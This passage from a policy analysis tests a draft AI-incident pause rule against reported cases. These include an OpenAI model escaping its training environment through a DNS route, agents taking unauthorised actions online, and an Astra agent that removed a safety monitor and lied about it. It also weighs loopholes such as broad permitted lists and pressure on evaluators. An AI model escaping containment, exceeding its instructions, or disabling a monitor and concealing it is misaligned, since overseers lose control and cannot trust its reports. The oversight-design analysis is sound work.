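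Anthropic would also have had to pause under the incident clause, because its models had gained access to three real computer systems. But the draft would have missed some of that summer's other incidents. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the test where it took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's agents were supposed to search the federal websites where they exceeded their instructions. In both cases, the permitted list could have included the systems the agents contacted. A broader trigger could cover any action beyond an agent's instructions, but staff and auditors would often disagree about whether one had occurred.

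### The September escape and the October 1 restart

The incident clause would clearly have applied to the escape on September 20. OpenAI would have missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours, and Calder could have established this from timestamps.

The wider pause would have been due by September 21. If it began on September 25, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by four days, and Calder could have confirmed this from the job logs.

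The next table compares the public evidence for the October 1 restart with the draft's requirements.

| Requirement | Public evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider publishes the tests in the first week | OpenAI announced two conditions of its own, without a pass mark | No |
| The developer has repaired the cause or compensated for it | OpenAI blocked the DNS route at two independent layers and abandoned the model | Probably |
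| It has searched for similar faults | OpenAI's agents attacked the environment, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found | Probably |
| Violations occur in under 1 in 10,000 tasks | OpenAI hasn't published a rate | Not shown |
| An outsider confirms all this in writing | OpenAI hasn't named anyone with this role | No |
| Work returns in stages | OpenAI gave one restart date for RL training and internal inference | Not shown |

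The restart therefore wouldn't have met the draft rule, though this doesn't show that it was unsafe. OpenAI had made no promise to involve an outsider, and it may have measured a rate or returned in stages without publishing the details.

The missing rate is the most serious gap, because OpenAI could have supplied it without anyone's help, by repeating its experiment with planted targets.

A staged restart would also have been useful. Exame reports that OpenAI considered its protections sufficient for resuming but admitted that future models might find other gaps, and the restarted run could produce one of those models. If Calder had confirmed everything on October 1, the draft rule would have limited the work to 1 percent of its normal volume until October 8, and then to 10 percent until October 15.

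The draft rule would also have applied to the Astra agent that removed a safety monitor and lied about it. The developer would have had an hour to restore the monitor or stop the work, but the one-hour limit is useful only if something other than the agent reports that a monitor is missing.

### Two ways around the draft

A determined developer could make the incident clause almost meaningless by writing long permitted lists. If an agent's list includes "public websites", the agent can send data almost anywhere without triggering a pause. The developer can't leave the list empty, either. Exame reports that even OpenAI's offline training environment isn't physically disconnected, because it needs some connections to operate.

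Calder could close this loophole by approving every list before training begins. If the developer has 1,000 training environments and Calder spends two hours on each, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. At $200 an hour, they would cost $400,000, far less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Forlini OpenAI had probably spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The delay would be a greater burden than the fees, because researchers often change their environments and each new connection would have to wait for approval. Calder could let them reuse approved lists, but it would then need to check that the environments using each list were alike.

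The developer could also put pressure on Calder. The draft lets Calder interpret the wording, set the tests and approve the restart, so a developer that hires a lenient evaluator can comply with every clause and still resume whenever it likes. The draft doesn't protect a strict evaluator from losing its contract, and an evaluator that expects to be replaced may become less strict.

The developer could close this route by paying five years of fees in advance into a fund it doesn't control and letting an independent body choose any replacement. It would then be stuck with Calder even if Calder proved slow or incompetent. A second evaluator could check Calder's decisions, but checking only a sample would be a weak safeguard because pauses are rare. If a developer pauses three times a year and the second evaluator reviews a random quarter of restarts, it has a 42 percent chance of reviewing none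 in a given year (0.75^3).

The second evaluator would therefore have to review every restart, which would roughly double the cost of outside review and could lengthen each pause. The extra review would also give more outsiders access to developers' secrets, so many developers would resist it even if they could afford the fees.
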